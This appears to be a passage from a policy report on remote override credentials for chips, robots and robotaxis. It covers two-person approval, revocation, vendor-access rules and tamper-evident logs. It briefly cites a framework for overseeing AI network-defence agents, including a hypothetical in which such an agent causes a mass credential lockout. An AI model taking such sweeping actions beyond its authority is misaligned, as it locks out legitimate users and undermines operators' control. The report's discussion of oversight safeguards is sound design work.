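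A location check alone does not stop anyone from using a smuggled chip. A smuggler could keep the chip offline, and the authorities would know only that it had not responded. To prevent its use, they would need a chip that stops working without regular permission. That would turn the location check into a remote switch, with the risks of one. If the permission server failed, data centres that had broken no rules could all shut down at once. Wrongful shutdowns could also multiply because a remote lock is so easy to use, as USASF's wrongly disabled cars showed.

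Nvidia, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, opposes building kill switches into them. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that such a switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, and accepted features such as remote phone wiping only because the user controls them. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. The company had a strong commercial reason to object to kill switches, since buyers in China or elsewhere may avoid chips that Washington can turn off.

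The objection is persuasive against remote disabling but weaker against location checks. A check in which the chip signs a random number gives outsiders no way to stop the chip, although it reveals something about the owner, and a badly designed check could add a security flaw. Nvidia itself said in December 2025 that it was developing monitoring software, including location data, which customers could choose to install. A smuggler would not install it, but an honest data centre might well use it to show that its chips are where they should be.

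Senator Tom Cotton introduced the main US bill, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025, and a bipartisan group that included Foster introduced a version in the House. As introduced, the bill would require location verification on export-controlled AI chips within 180 days of becoming law, but it would not require a kill switch. Sellers would have to report chips that had apparently been diverted or tampered with, and the government would study further security measures. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill as of early December 2026.

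Even a strict version of the rule would apply only to chips sold after it took effect. The millions already in use could still run any downloaded model that fits on them.

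## Limiting and withdrawing override credentials

Anyone with a working credential can use an override, whether it controls a robotaxi, a lender's lock or an AI agent's accounts. Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery robots in hospitals and a thief obtains one override credential. The harm the thief can do depends mostly on how the company designed its credentials.

### Making a stolen credential less useful

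If each robot in a fleet of 1,000 has its own key, someone who steals a key can reach only one robot, and the company can replace that key without changing the other 999. Unitree's robot dogs, by contrast, share one key. Staff who look after many robots can't practically carry 1,000 keys, so they usually log in to a server that gives them a token for the robot that needs help. An intruder who takes over this server can reach every robot, as someone with a shared key could. Separate keys therefore protect well against a careless employee or a stolen robot, but poorly against a break-in at the company.

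The company can also limit each credential to one task. A token might let its holder move robot 412 forward by up to ten metres and do nothing else, so a thief couldn't use it to open the robot's medicine drawer or replace its software. Qin and colleagues compared their simulated control layer for robots with five alternatives, and the methods that checked actions beforehand were about equally good at blocking forbidden ones. The choice of checking software may therefore matter less than how narrow the permissions are. But narrow permissions slow people down, and staff who need a new token several times an hour will press for a broader one.

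A thief can copy an employee's password without the employee noticing. A hardware key is harder to copy because its secret stays inside a chip, which signs a random number from the server at each login. The thief needs the physical key, and the employee will probably notice it's missing by the next shift. The key doesn't help if the thief takes over the employee's computer while a session is open.

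Short expiry times limit how long a stolen token works. A token found in an old file is useless if it expired after ten minutes, but could work for months if it was valid for a year. A thief who can log in as the employee can still request new tokens, so a company also needs to protect the login.

For the most dangerous commands, such as sending new software to all 1,000 robots, the company can require approval from more than one person. Someone who steals one credential can then request such a command but can't carry it out alone. This works only if no single administrator can switch the requirement off.

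### The two-person rule in numbers

Suppose five people hold credentials. Each credential has a 2 per cent chance of being compromised each year, through theft or the holder's dishonesty. When the company needs an approval, each holder is reachable 90 per cent of the time.

If any one of them can approve a command:

- The yearly risk that an attacker can approve it is 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 per cent.
- The chance of reaching at least one holder is 1 − 0.1⁵ = 99.999 per cent.

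If the command needs two approvals, one compromised credential is no longer enough, so the chance of exactly one also comes off the risk:

- The yearly risk is 1 − 0.98⁵ − (5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴) ≈ 0.38 per cent.
- The chance of reaching at least two holders is 1 − 0.1⁵ − (5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴) ≈ 99.95 per cent.

Requiring the second approval makes the risk 25 times smaller, but the company then fails to get its approvals about once in 2,200 attempts instead of once in 100,000. That tradeoff is worthwhile for a software update, which can usually wait an hour.

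These figures assume that the holders' credentials fail independently of one another. That assumption does not hold if all five holders log in through the same system, because an intruder who controls it can pose as any of them and supply every approval. The last column of the table adds a 1 per cent yearly chance of such a break-in.

| Approvals needed | Yearly risk if independent | Chance of reaching enough holders | Yearly risk with a shared login system |
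|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 99.999% | 10.5% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 99.95% | 1.4% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 99.1% | 1.01% |
| 5 of 5 | Practically nil | 59% | 1.0% |

With a shared login system, the risk under the two-person rule is nearly four times what the simple calculation gives, and no number of extra approvals can bring it below 1 per cent. The company also fails to get two approvals about three times as often if the login system is down for 0.1 per cent of the time, or nine hours a year. The company would do better to put the approvers on separate login systems and have each robot check both signatures itself.

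People can also fail together. An attacker who fools one employee will probably try the same trick on the other four, and an earthquake could make all five unreachable.

Another simplification makes the risk look too high, because the 0.38 per cent includes years in which the company cancelled one stolen credential months before a thief took another. If the company cancels each credential within 30 days of its theft, both work at the same time in only about one case in six, and the risk of thieves defeating the two-person rule falls to roughly 0.06 per cent.

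The calculation also depends on the second person looking at the request before approving it. Guidance from the US standards agency NIST, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, suggests rotating who does the job so that two people have less opportunity to collude.

Two approvals can take too long in an emergency. Under an earlier wording of the guidance, in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, organisations do not require them when public safety needs an immediate response. The newer wording only tells organisations to consider the risk. That seems better for moving machines, because a hasty stop can itself be dangerous.

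Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose a framework for AI agents that defend computer networks. It requires two approvals for high-impact actions that affect customers' systems or people's accounts, but it gives a qualified operator at least two independent channels for halting the agent. The researchers have tested it only on hypothetical scenarios. For the hospital robots, a similar rule could let one nurse stop a robot in a corridor but require two engineers to change the software on every robot.

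### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

An early form of split control is the permissive action link, a coded lock that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Soldiers holding a weapon could not detonate it until someone else supplied the code. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, explains that the main worry was capture. Some weapons were with allied forces, and others with front-line units in West Germany that a Soviet-led invasion might have overrun. The locks also stopped a desperate junior officer from using a weapon without permission.

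Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that launch crews' checklists included a code of eight zeros until 1977. His account is the source of a popular story that this was the secret code for America's nuclear weapons for years. Bellovin points out that Blair had confused the permissive action link, which is inside the weapon, with the controls for launching the missile, which used the code he described.

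Whether the launch controls used eight zeros remains disputed. Maggelet (2019), in *US Nuclear Weapons Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert*, objects that the panel had only six code wheels. The Air Force told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile, but crews could still have kept the panel set to zeros. According to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, a correct code only enables the missile, and the crew must then take a separate step to launch it.

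Bellovin did not find the story of the zeros particularly surprising, because the Pentagon was very worried that a faulty lock or procedure might prevent it from using its weapons. Robot operators may have a milder version of the same worry. Staff who fear being locked out more than they fear a thief may well choose an easy code or tape the password to the machine.

### When people leave and machines change hands

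The rules for North America's power grid set strict deadlines for revoking access. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them in the United States. Under myctrl.tools' *CIP-004-7 5.1*, a utility must remove a person's remote access within 24 hours of a termination, though it can delete the account later. When an employee changes jobs within the company, myctrl.tools' *CIP-004-7 5.2* sets the deadline at the end of the day after the utility decides that the person no longer needs the access. A robot company with a similar rule would also have to end any open session, because cancelling a login does not always disconnect someone using it.

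Contractors' credentials are harder to withdraw because the utility may not know that a contractor's worker has left. Hattery, in *Enforcement Explained*, describes cases at ReliabilityFirst, a regional body that enforces the grid rules, in which vendors sometimes waited months to tell a utility that a worker had left or even been fired, some despite contracts requiring prompt notice. The utility then missed a 24-hour deadline by months without knowing it.

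Hattery suggests that vendors send a list of their current staff every day. Some utilities check every week for people who have not used their access and ask whether they still need it. This weekly check catches forgotten accounts, but it would miss an account that a fired worker is still using, which is the most dangerous kind. Credentials could expire every week unless the contractor confirms that the holder still works there. That would limit the damage even if nobody reports a departure, provided that the contractor doesn't confirm everybody automatically.

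Replacing a whole contractor takes more planning. The operator needs a list of all the contractor's accounts, including those that programs use, so that it can close them together. Before closing them, it should also give the new contractor access and test that the access works. Otherwise nobody may be able to help a stuck robot on the day of the change.

When someone sells a robot, their phone may still be able to unlock or track it. A reset can remove the seller's credentials, but the vendor must also delete them from its server, which may otherwise restore them when the robot reconnects. The vendor also has to decide who can order a reset. Letting anyone do it by pressing a button helps thieves, but requiring the previous owner to do it may leave a buyer stuck if that owner has died or gone bankrupt. Having a person check proof of purchase is slower but handles both cases. The seller also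 has a reason to erase the robot, because it may contain the password to the seller's network.

Override credentials are hardest to withdraw when the vendor closes. Its robots will still accept software signed with its key, so if a bankruptcy trustee sells the key, the buyer gains control over every robot that trusts it. If the key leaks after the vendor has closed, there may be nobody left to revoke it. Before closing, the vendor could send a final update that makes each robot trust a key belonging to the robot's owner instead, but robots that are switched off at the time would miss it.

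### A robot that misses the message

Revocation has the same problem even when the vendor is thriving, because a device has to be notified that a credential is no longer valid. If a delivery robot spends ten days in a basement without a connection, a remote attacker can't reach it either, but a former employee standing next to it might connect directly with a revoked credential that the robot would still treat as valid.

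Many systems use a revocation list, a signed list of cancelled credentials that each device downloads regularly. Another approach is to issue credentials that expire quickly and stop renewing them for anyone who leaves. The table compares a year-long credential, used with a revocation list that robots download once a day, to a token that expires after one hour.

| Situation | Year-long credential and daily list | One-hour token |
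|---|---|---|
| The company cancels a credential and the robot is online | It works for up to 24 more hours | It works for up to 1 more hour |
| The company cancels a credential and the robot is offline for ten days | It works for about ten more days | It works for up to 1 more hour |
| The company's login server is down for six hours | Staff keep their access | Staff lose access within an hour |

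A robot that is offline can't receive updates to the revocation list, so it may accept a credential that has been withdrawn. Short-lived tokens expire without an update, but operators can't get new ones when the server is offline. A company could make robots refuse every credential until they have a fresh list, but then a server outage would also prevent operators from overriding them.

Expiry also depends on the robot's clock. If the battery runs flat and the clock resets to an earlier date, the robot may accept a token that expired months ago. If the clock runs fast, the robot may reject a valid one. A robot that has lost the time should allow only its least dangerous functions until it checks the time with a trusted source.

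For ordinary remote work, the short-lived token is usually better. The remote assistant needs a connection anyway, and a company can run a second login server in another city.

### How expiry can lock out rescuers

Emergency access is different because the login server may be down when rescuers need to override a robot. Suppose a blackout shuts down the server for six hours while a robot is blocking a hospital corridor. A firefighter's one-hour token will expire within the first hour, and the robot, as designed, will then reject the firefighter's commands for at least five hours.

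A longer-lasting token would solve this, but a thief could also use it for longer. The company can reduce this conflict by giving rescuers a token that lasts a whole shift but allows very little, perhaps only releasing the robot's wheels so that two people can push it aside. A thief could use the token to cause a nuisance for a day, but only while next to the robot.

Another option is a grace period, in which a robot that has lost its connection accepts recently expired credentials. A thief could block the connection on purpose to start the grace period, so it should cover the same harmless functions and never software changes or driving at speed. A physical key in a sealed box on the robot works without a server, but somebody has to replace the seal and record each use.

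A mistaken revocation can also lock out many people at once. Kang and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI security agent causes a mass lockout, and they propose removing the agent's authority to cancel credentials across a whole organisation. A similar precaution makes sense for human administrators, who could cancel one account on their own but need a colleague's approval to cancel 500.

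### What the grid rules require of vendors' access

The North American grid rules are a working example of how an operator can control a vendor's access. According to Alrich (2016), they originated in a FERC instruction that utilities should log and control every remote session a vendor starts. FERC was especially concerned about machine-to-machine connections, which could reach grid equipment without credentials or encryption. For example, a vendor's server might connect every night to collect data without anyone at either company taking part.

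The resulting standard, CIP-005, centrally requires a utility to have ways to determine which vendor sessions are active and to disable them, including the automatic ones. NERC's *CIP-005-7 Summary of Changes* (2020) shows that a later version extended similar duties to the systems that control logins and doors. For those systems, the utility must also be able to control whether the vendor can reconnect. This matters because a program that loses its connection may restore it seconds later.

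In the hospital, an equivalent rule might give staff a screen showing that a vendor's engineer has been connected to robot 412 since 10:40, with a button to disconnect the engineer. But staff might not understand what the engineer was doing, and the two requirements set no deadline for ending a session. Ending a session also does not undo changes the vendor has already made.

Most of the grid's computer systems are in the "low impact" category, which has fewer requirements. An attack on one would do limited harm, but a coordinated attack on many could do much more, as with a fleet of small robots. Folkerth, in *The Lighthouse*, explains that since 1 April 2026 utilities have also needed a way to identify and disable vendors' remote access to these systems, and to detect malicious traffic in it. The rule does not define "vendor". Folkerth recommends treating outside workers with remote access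 as vendors unless they get the same screening and training as employees and use equipment the utility issues and manages. Robot operators could use this test for their own remote contractors.

A further version will require utilities to authenticate remote users of low-impact systems and protect their login details in transit. Two commenters objected that it requires utilities to detect attacks but says too little about how to respond. FERC approved it anyway in *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026), noting that utilities must already have response plans. The objection would be more serious for moving robots, since an alarm about a hostile session is of little use if nobody is required to end the session within minutes.

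Another difficulty is that some old equipment can't support the required controls. NERC's *CIP-005-8 Technical Rationale* (2024) keeps extra security controls for vendor access in the next version of the standard. But several requirements in the updated grid rules, which take effect on 1 April 2028, will apply only "per system capability", so a utility can claim an exception if its equipment can't comply. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) reports that FERC objected to letting utilities claim exceptions without telling anyone, and ordered NERC to develop criteria and reporting requirements for them and to publish anonymised data on them in an annual report to the commission. A rule for robots would probably need something similar, because some older machines can't support a separate login for each person.

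The grid model works because the utility and the vendor it monitors are usually different companies. Under the same model, a robotaxi company that builds and runs its own cars would be monitoring only its own staff.

### How IEC 62443 differs

IEC 62443, an international family of standards for industrial control systems, covers many of the same topics. NERC places duties on utilities, while much of IEC 62443 describes what service providers and equipment must be able to do. It has four security levels, each with more requirements than the one below. The table draws on two summaries from the research data collection of TU Wien, a technical university, *IEC 62443 3-3* for systems and *IEC 62443 2-4* for service providers.

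| Matter | NERC's grid rules | IEC 62443 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a remote session | The utility must be able to identify active vendor sessions | From level 2, the system can refuse access over an untrusted network until someone in an assigned role approves it |
| Ending a session | The utility must be able to disable vendor access | From level 2, a user can end it, or it ends after a period of inactivity |
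| A contractor's worker leaves | The utility must remove remote access within 24 hours | The service provider must be able to tell the owner, usually by an agreed deadline |
| Approval by two people | Not among the vendor access requirements described here | Level 4 only, for actions that could seriously affect the industrial process |

Level 4 is a high threshold for requiring two-person approval, given how much it can reduce the risk, and software makers don't always provide it. *iec62443-4-2-FR-2*, a table from the Civil Infrastructure Platform (CIP, an open-source project unrelated to NERC's CIP standards), lists two-person approval as unsupported. It does list a "supervisor override", which IEC 62443 requires from level 3. This lets a supervisor lift someone's normal restrictions for a set time or a particular sequence of events, much like break-glass access.

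IEC 62443 addresses the danger of locking people out more clearly than the grid rules on vendor access do. It requires that logins not hinder emergency actions, and it makes exceptions for control room workstations to the rule that repeated failed logins block an account. From security level 2 up, it also requires that owners be able to erase secret keys from equipment they take out of service, which would help when a hospital sells its robots.

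A hospital buying robots could use both models by requiring the IEC functions in the purchase contract and making its own staff responsible for watching the vendor's sessions and cutting them off. If it buys only the functions, the software may include an approval step that nobody has switched on.

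## Records that can show how an override was used

Hospital staff who see that a vendor's engineer is connected to one of their robots can end the session. But if the robot hits a patient a week later, they will need a record of what the engineer did. Missing records have left several disputes unresolved. Nobody outside Baidu knows what its servers sent to the cars in Wuhan, and there appears to be no public record of who used the tunnel into Unitree's robot dogs.

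### What a useful entry holds

An entry that reads "14:32, vehicle moved" is of little use to an investigator. A better one covers seven things:

- *Who acted.* The entry should identify one person, which is impossible if several people share a login. If somebody else asked for the action, it should name that person too.
- *Under what authority.* This means the permission the person used, its limits and when it expired. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from a privacy professionals' association, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends documenting the named reviewer, that person's power to decide and what triggers an intervention.
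- *What they saw.* The log should keep the pictures and messages on the person's screen at the time.
- *The command.* The log needs the exact instruction, because a summary can hide a mistake.
- *The machine's response.* The machine may have obeyed, refused or changed the command, and it may have tried to obey and failed.
- *The time.* Both ends should record it, using clocks that they regularly check against a trusted source.
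- *Refused and failed attempts.* A series of rejected commands may be the first sign of a stolen credential.

The table shows two invented entries for the driverless taxi that a fire captain wants moved from the exit of a fire station.

| Field | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 212 | 213 |
| Who acted | Assistant 17, logged in with a hardware key | Assistant 17 |
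| Who asked | Fire captain, confirmed by a call to the dispatcher | The same captain |
| Authority | Permission 88: move up to 10 metres, expires 14:40 | Permission 88 |
| What the assistant saw | Front and rear cameras, 14:31:50 to 14:32:10 | Front and rear cameras, 14:33:20 to 14:33:45 |
| Command | Move forward 10 metres | Move forward 10 metres |
| Sent and received | 14:32:10.10 and 14:32:10.25 | 14:33:45.30 and 14:33:45.46 |
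| Response | Refused: hose across the path | Moved 9.8 metres, then immobilised |
| Driving software | Version 6.2 | Version 6.2 |

Without the first entry, the 95-second delay would look like the assistant's fault. The log records the permission's number but not the token, so that a thief who copies the log can't get a valid token from it.

The pictures are the part of the record most likely to be missing, and they can be decisive evidence. In the Austin school bus case, a saved copy of the screen could show whether the assistant had a poor picture or was careless, which the word "No" in a log can't.

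Small clock errors can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose a company's server records a "proceed" command at 09:00:05, and the car records that it braked for a child at 09:00:04, so the braking seems to have come first. If the car's clock was two seconds slow, the car actually braked at 09:00:06, a second after the command. Satellite signals or a time server can keep both clocks accurate to well under a second. The log should also note when each clock was last corrected and by how much.

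Kang and colleagues, whose framework covers AI agents that defend computer networks, would also link each command to the exact model, prompt, policy and software versions that produced it. Without that link, an investigator may test the current software and find nothing wrong when an earlier version caused the accident. They propose measuring a log's completeness by the share of required items available after an incident, with a default pass mark of 95 per cent. A log with 19 of 20 required items would therefore pass, even if the missing item is the name of the person who gave the command.

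### What the robotaxi companies record

All seven companies that answered Senator Markey said that they log remote assistance, but they described their logs in very different detail.

| Company | What it records | When staff review it | What it disclosed about storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | The whole session, tied to the assistant's user identification | To improve the product, and after any crash during a session | No details |
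| May Mobility | Every proposal, login attempts, and the assistant's screen for the whole shift | Regularly, and after incidents | Discards the raw data stream after the session and deletes logs after a set period |
| Motional | Remote interactions | In audits and incident investigations | Follows a retention policy that it did not describe |
| Nuro | Every remote interaction | In continuous monitoring and audits | No details |
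| Tesla | All remote actions throughout the session | Weekly for selected sessions, and after crashes | Encrypts or de-identifies vehicle data and restricts access to it |
| Waymo | Every interaction, in its own databases | In regular audits and after crashes | No details |
| Zoox | Everything an assistant enters | When a review or audit is necessary | No details |

Aurora starts recording as soon as an assistant opens the software. This is a good choice because a log that began with the first command would not show an assistant who looks at a truck's surroundings for no reason and never sends a suggestion.

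May Mobility does not keep the raw data that a car streams to an assistant after the session ends. The screen recording may still preserve what the assistant saw, probably at lower quality. But May Mobility makes these recordings for training and operational improvement, and it did not disclose how long it keeps them. If it deletes them before a complaint arrives, the vehicle's log will show what the assistant proposed but not why.

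Tesla's letter describes weekly audits of selected sessions and random checks of requests for help, in which experienced staff judge whether the remote worker acted correctly. Sampling is a sensible way to find habits, but it is much worse at finding a single act of misuse. Tesla has not disclosed what share of sessions it audits. If it were 5 per cent, someone who misused a car once would have a 95 per cent chance of escaping notice, while someone who did it once a week for a year would have about a 7 per cent chance (0.95⁵²). Auditors could do better by always checking the riskiest sessions, such as every remote takeover, and sampling the rest.

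Motional and Aurora also use their records to improve their products, and Motional turns some human-reviewed plans into training data for its cars. This gives both companies a commercial reason to keep good logs. But engineers working on lane changes have little need to know which police officer requested one, so a log designed mainly for engineers may leave out who requested an action and under what authority.

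None of the seven companies gave a specific retention period for its logs. Each company keeps its own log, and none described a way for an outsider to detect later changes to it. That omission matters because, after a crash, the company that holds the log may also be the one facing a lawsuit.

### A chain of hashes

A tamper-evident log is designed to reveal later changes to it. It usually relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any piece of data into a number of fixed length, called a hash. A common hash function, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes whether the input is a word or a film. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

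A hash chain links each entry to the one before it:

1. The computer hashes the first entry.
2. It attaches that hash to the second entry and hashes the two together.
3. It attaches the new hash to the third entry and hashes again. The final hash now depends on all three entries.

Suppose assistant 17 unlocks a car's doors without permission, and someone later changes "17" to "22" to shift the blame. The hashes in this table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

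| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:32, assistant 17 moves the car | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:40, assistant 17 unlocks the doors | a93b | 52d0 |
| 3 | 14:55, assistant 22 reboots the system | 0f84 | e6b7 |

If the forger changes only the text, anyone who recalculates the second hash gets 52d0, which doesn't match the a93b in the log. If the forger also replaces a93b with 52d0, the third hash, 0f84, no longer matches, because the computer calculated it from a93b.

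A more careful forger recalculates every hash from the changed entry onward. The log is then consistent and ends in e6b7. Only someone who wrote down the original final hash, 0f84, can detect the change. A hash chain that stays inside one company therefore gives outsiders very little protection from that company. The company has to give the final hash to somebody else before anyone has a reason to alter the log.

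### Proving one entry among a million

A checker has to recalculate every later link in a hash chain to check an early entry against the final hash. This is slow for a long log and may require showing the checker thousands of entries about other people. A Merkle tree avoids both problems by combining the hashes in pairs.

With the same three entries, the computer first hashes each one separately. It then hashes the first two hashes together to get a combined hash, and hashes that with the hash of entry 3 to get the root. If someone changes entry 2, its hash changes, and so do the combined hash and the root.

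Suppose a court already has the root and wants to check entry 2. The company supplies the text of entry 2 and only the hashes of entries 1 and 3, so the court's expert can do the check without reading those two entries. The expert hashes entry 2, combines the result with the hash of entry 1, and combines that with the hash of entry 3. If the final result matches the root, entry 2 is the original.

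Each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below it. A million entries shrink to 500,000 pairs, then 250,000, and reach a single root after 20 levels, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The proof needs one hash from each level:

- 20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

That is about as much data as a short paragraph of text. A log of a billion entries would need only 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

The hashes of the other entries can still leak information if those entries are easy to guess. Someone who suspects that a certain assistant unlocked a car one afternoon could write out the entry for every possible time, hash each version, and look for a match. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

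### Actions that never reach the log

Hashes protect a log entry only after somebody has written it. They can't reveal an action that nobody logged, and they protect false and true entries alike. If a company's log repeated Tesla's misleading report that its automated system was "verified engaged" in crashes that happened under remote driving, the hash of that entry would still be valid. A hash also can't show that assistant 22 was using assistant 17's unlocked computer.

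A second log, kept on the robot itself, can expose many missing entries. Suppose the company's server lists five commands to a robot on Monday, while the robot's own log lists six. The sixth command came from somewhere else, perhaps a thief with a copied key or an engineer using an unofficial tool. If the server lists six and the robot only five, one command probably never reached the robot. The comparison fails if the same person can change both logs, and a vendor that can replace a robot's software may well be able to do so. A hidden channel might also bypass the robot's log. The owner's router could still record the connection, but not its contents if it was encrypted.

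Sequence numbers make deletions easier to see. If a log goes from entry 211 to 213, an entry is missing. But deleting the last three entries leaves no gap, so the robot should report its latest number at regular intervals, even when nothing has happened. If it reports 216 at noon and the company's log ends at 213, three entries are missing. Sequence numbers also preserve the order of events when a clock is wrong.

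The third remedy is to send copies to an outside party, such as a regulator or an independent archive. The company can send only the root of the log's Merkle tree, which reveals nothing about the entries. Sending a 32-byte root every ten minutes takes only 4,608 bytes a day. Someone at the company could still change an entry in the minutes before the next root goes out, so a dangerous command should make the system send a new root immediately. If two outside parties receive the roots and compare them, the company also can't show one version of the log to a regulator and another to a court.

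Kang and colleagues recommend a one-way channel for high-risk AI agents, with hardware that lets data flow only from the agent to a separate store. An intruder who takes over the agent can't reach the old entries, but can still send false new ones. The channel would still help, because someone who breaks into a system to misuse an override has good reason to erase the evidence.

All three remedies depend on comparing the records. A company could have a computer do this every night and alert two people in different departments to any mismatch. Lost connections will probably cause most mismatches, so staff may start to ignore the alerts.

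### What the law requires

The main legal duties to keep such records differ widely in what they cover and how long the records must last.

| Law | What the record covers | How long | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Interventions in software, and versions of safety software | Five years after each upload | 20 January 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation, machines with self-evolving behaviour | Data on safety decisions | One year | 20 January 2027 |
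| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic logs of high-risk AI systems | At least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Use of automated lane keeping, including takeovers by the driver | Until newer data overwrites it | 2021 |
| California Vehicle Code, section 38750 | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a crash | Three years | Already in force |

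*Machinery.* The European Union's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) should cover most hospital delivery robots. It requires a machine to collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in its software, and of any change to the software or its configuration. This would help expose an undisclosed remote channel, because even the vendor's authorised changes must leave evidence. The regulation excludes road vehicles, trains, tractors and many household appliances, probably including robot vacuums.

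The duty may not cover ordinary overrides. Remotely replacing a robot's software is clearly an intervention in the software, but if an engineer only tells the robot to drive into a corridor, the software stays the same, and the manufacturer could argue that it has nothing to record. The five-year period also runs from the upload of a new software version, so it is unclear how long a record must be kept when nobody has uploaded one. In both cases in the table, the record's only purpose under the regulation is to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies.

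These duties start on 20 January 2027, according to Murphy's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* (2026). Manufacturers' associations have tried to delay them until 11 December 2027, when manufacturers must also comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) says the requirements are unclear and the technical standards would arrive only in late 2026. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports the associations' estimate that compliance costs more than €1 million for each basic machine design.

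The European Trade Union Confederation opposes a delay, arguing that the danger of remote access to machines has been known for years and that companies that have done nothing so far would not use the extra time. A basic record of software changes doesn't need a finished standard, though the manufacturers' complaint about the late standards is fair. There appears to be no public decision to grant the delay, so the January date still stands.

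Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the company that provides the system to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the organisation that uses the system. If a bank uses a vendor's credit-scoring model, whichever of the two hosts the model will probably hold most of the logs.

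In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act to set the two postponed start dates. The earlier date applies to the uses listed in the act, and the later one to regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly, and a vendor may keep selling new copies of an unchanged older system. Systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

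The same amendment stopped these three articles from applying directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The European Union's list of the parts of the AI Act that these requirements must reflect includes Articles 12 and 19 but omits Article 26. The manufacturer of a hospital robot may therefore have to keep logs while the hospital has no matching duty under these rules. That would be unfortunate, because the hospital's copy would be the obvious way to check the manufacturer's.

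UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping in cars, requires a recorder for events such as the system being switched on or off, the driver overriding it, and the system asking the driver to take over. This is separate from a car's ordinary event data recorder, which typically saves a few seconds of speed and braking data around a crash. Investigators of a crash involving an automated car also need to know who or what was driving. The regulation is written for cars with a driver in the seat, so the recorder doesn't have to identify a remote operator.

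California's section 38750 requires the company to preserve sensor data from before a crash, which would show a school bus in front of the car, but this applies only after a collision. The Waymo car that passed the bus in Austin hit nothing, so even California's law would not have required Waymo to preserve the data.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving comes closer to requiring a record of overrides. The vehicle's keeper must store data whenever the remote supervisor intervenes, and after accidents and near misses. The data includes commands sent to the vehicle from outside and details of the network connection, such as its delay. Other countries could adopt this rule fairly easily, and it would produce the evidence missing from the Austin and Wuhan cases. Adding a duty to record what the supervisor saw would improve it.

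### How long to keep the record

Misuse of an override can take years to discover. USASF had been wrongly disabling borrowers' cars for about seven years when a regulator sued it in August 2023. If USASF had deleted its records after six months, nearly all the evidence would have been gone by then. Keeping them for five years would have preserved everything since August 2018. Six months can also be too short for a crash investigation, which may last two years, unless the investigators quickly order the company to save the data.

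But a complete record of overrides may also include where passengers went and when, and sometimes their voices. Removing names helps less than it seems, because pickups from the same house every weekday morning practically identify the passenger. Companies can reduce the problem by collecting less. Motional's assistants have no access to the cameras or microphones inside the cabin, and Zoox's assistants can't see riders' personal information. Cameras outside the car still film people who never agreed to ride in it.

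Workers give up more privacy than passengers do. May Mobility records its assistants' screens for entire shifts, and managers watch them live. Tesla uses software to check for signs of inattention, and Waymo measures how quickly and correctly each assistant answers. But if an assistant gave a wrong answer because the picture was blurred, the recording is their best defence against blame.

The same record can also make people worse at their jobs. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of the ethics of using drone swarms in emergencies, Longo (2026) points out that operators act with later reviews in mind. Longo also warns that audit trails can show control on paper without helping anyone to exercise judgement. For a remote assistant, keeping the car waiting may be the easiest decision to defend afterwards, even when an ambulance is stuck behind it. A company could reduce this pressure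 by also reviewing delays, and by treating honest mistakes differently from misuse. Aurora, for example, investigates errors to see whether its software or procedures need to change.

A single retention period for the whole record would be a poor compromise, because the parts that investigators need longest are mostly the least intrusive. One possible division is:

| Part of the record | How long | Reason |
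|---|---|---|
| Who acted, authority, command, response and times | Five years | Misuse may stay hidden for years |
| Pictures and sound from around the command | 90 days, or until an investigation ends | They explain the decision but show passengers and bystanders |
| Recording of the worker's whole shift | One week | Most of it has nothing to do with an override |
| Hashes | Indefinitely | They reveal almost nothing once the entry is gone |

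The 90 days give a passenger time to complain, or a school district time to find a violation on a bus's camera. A crash, a complaint or a request from the police or a fire crew should automatically stop deletion. Five years is a long time to keep a worker's name next to every command. The company could replace the name with a code after a few months and have a separate department keep the list that matches codes to names.

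A company can delete an entry from a tamper-evident log by erasing the entry and its random number but keeping the hash. Every other entry can still be verified against the root, and the hash proves that the deleted entry existed without revealing what it contained. A company could abuse this by deleting an embarrassing entry early and blaming its retention policy, so the log should record the date of each deletion, the rule that allowed it and the person who approved it.

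## Outside audit, investigation and liability

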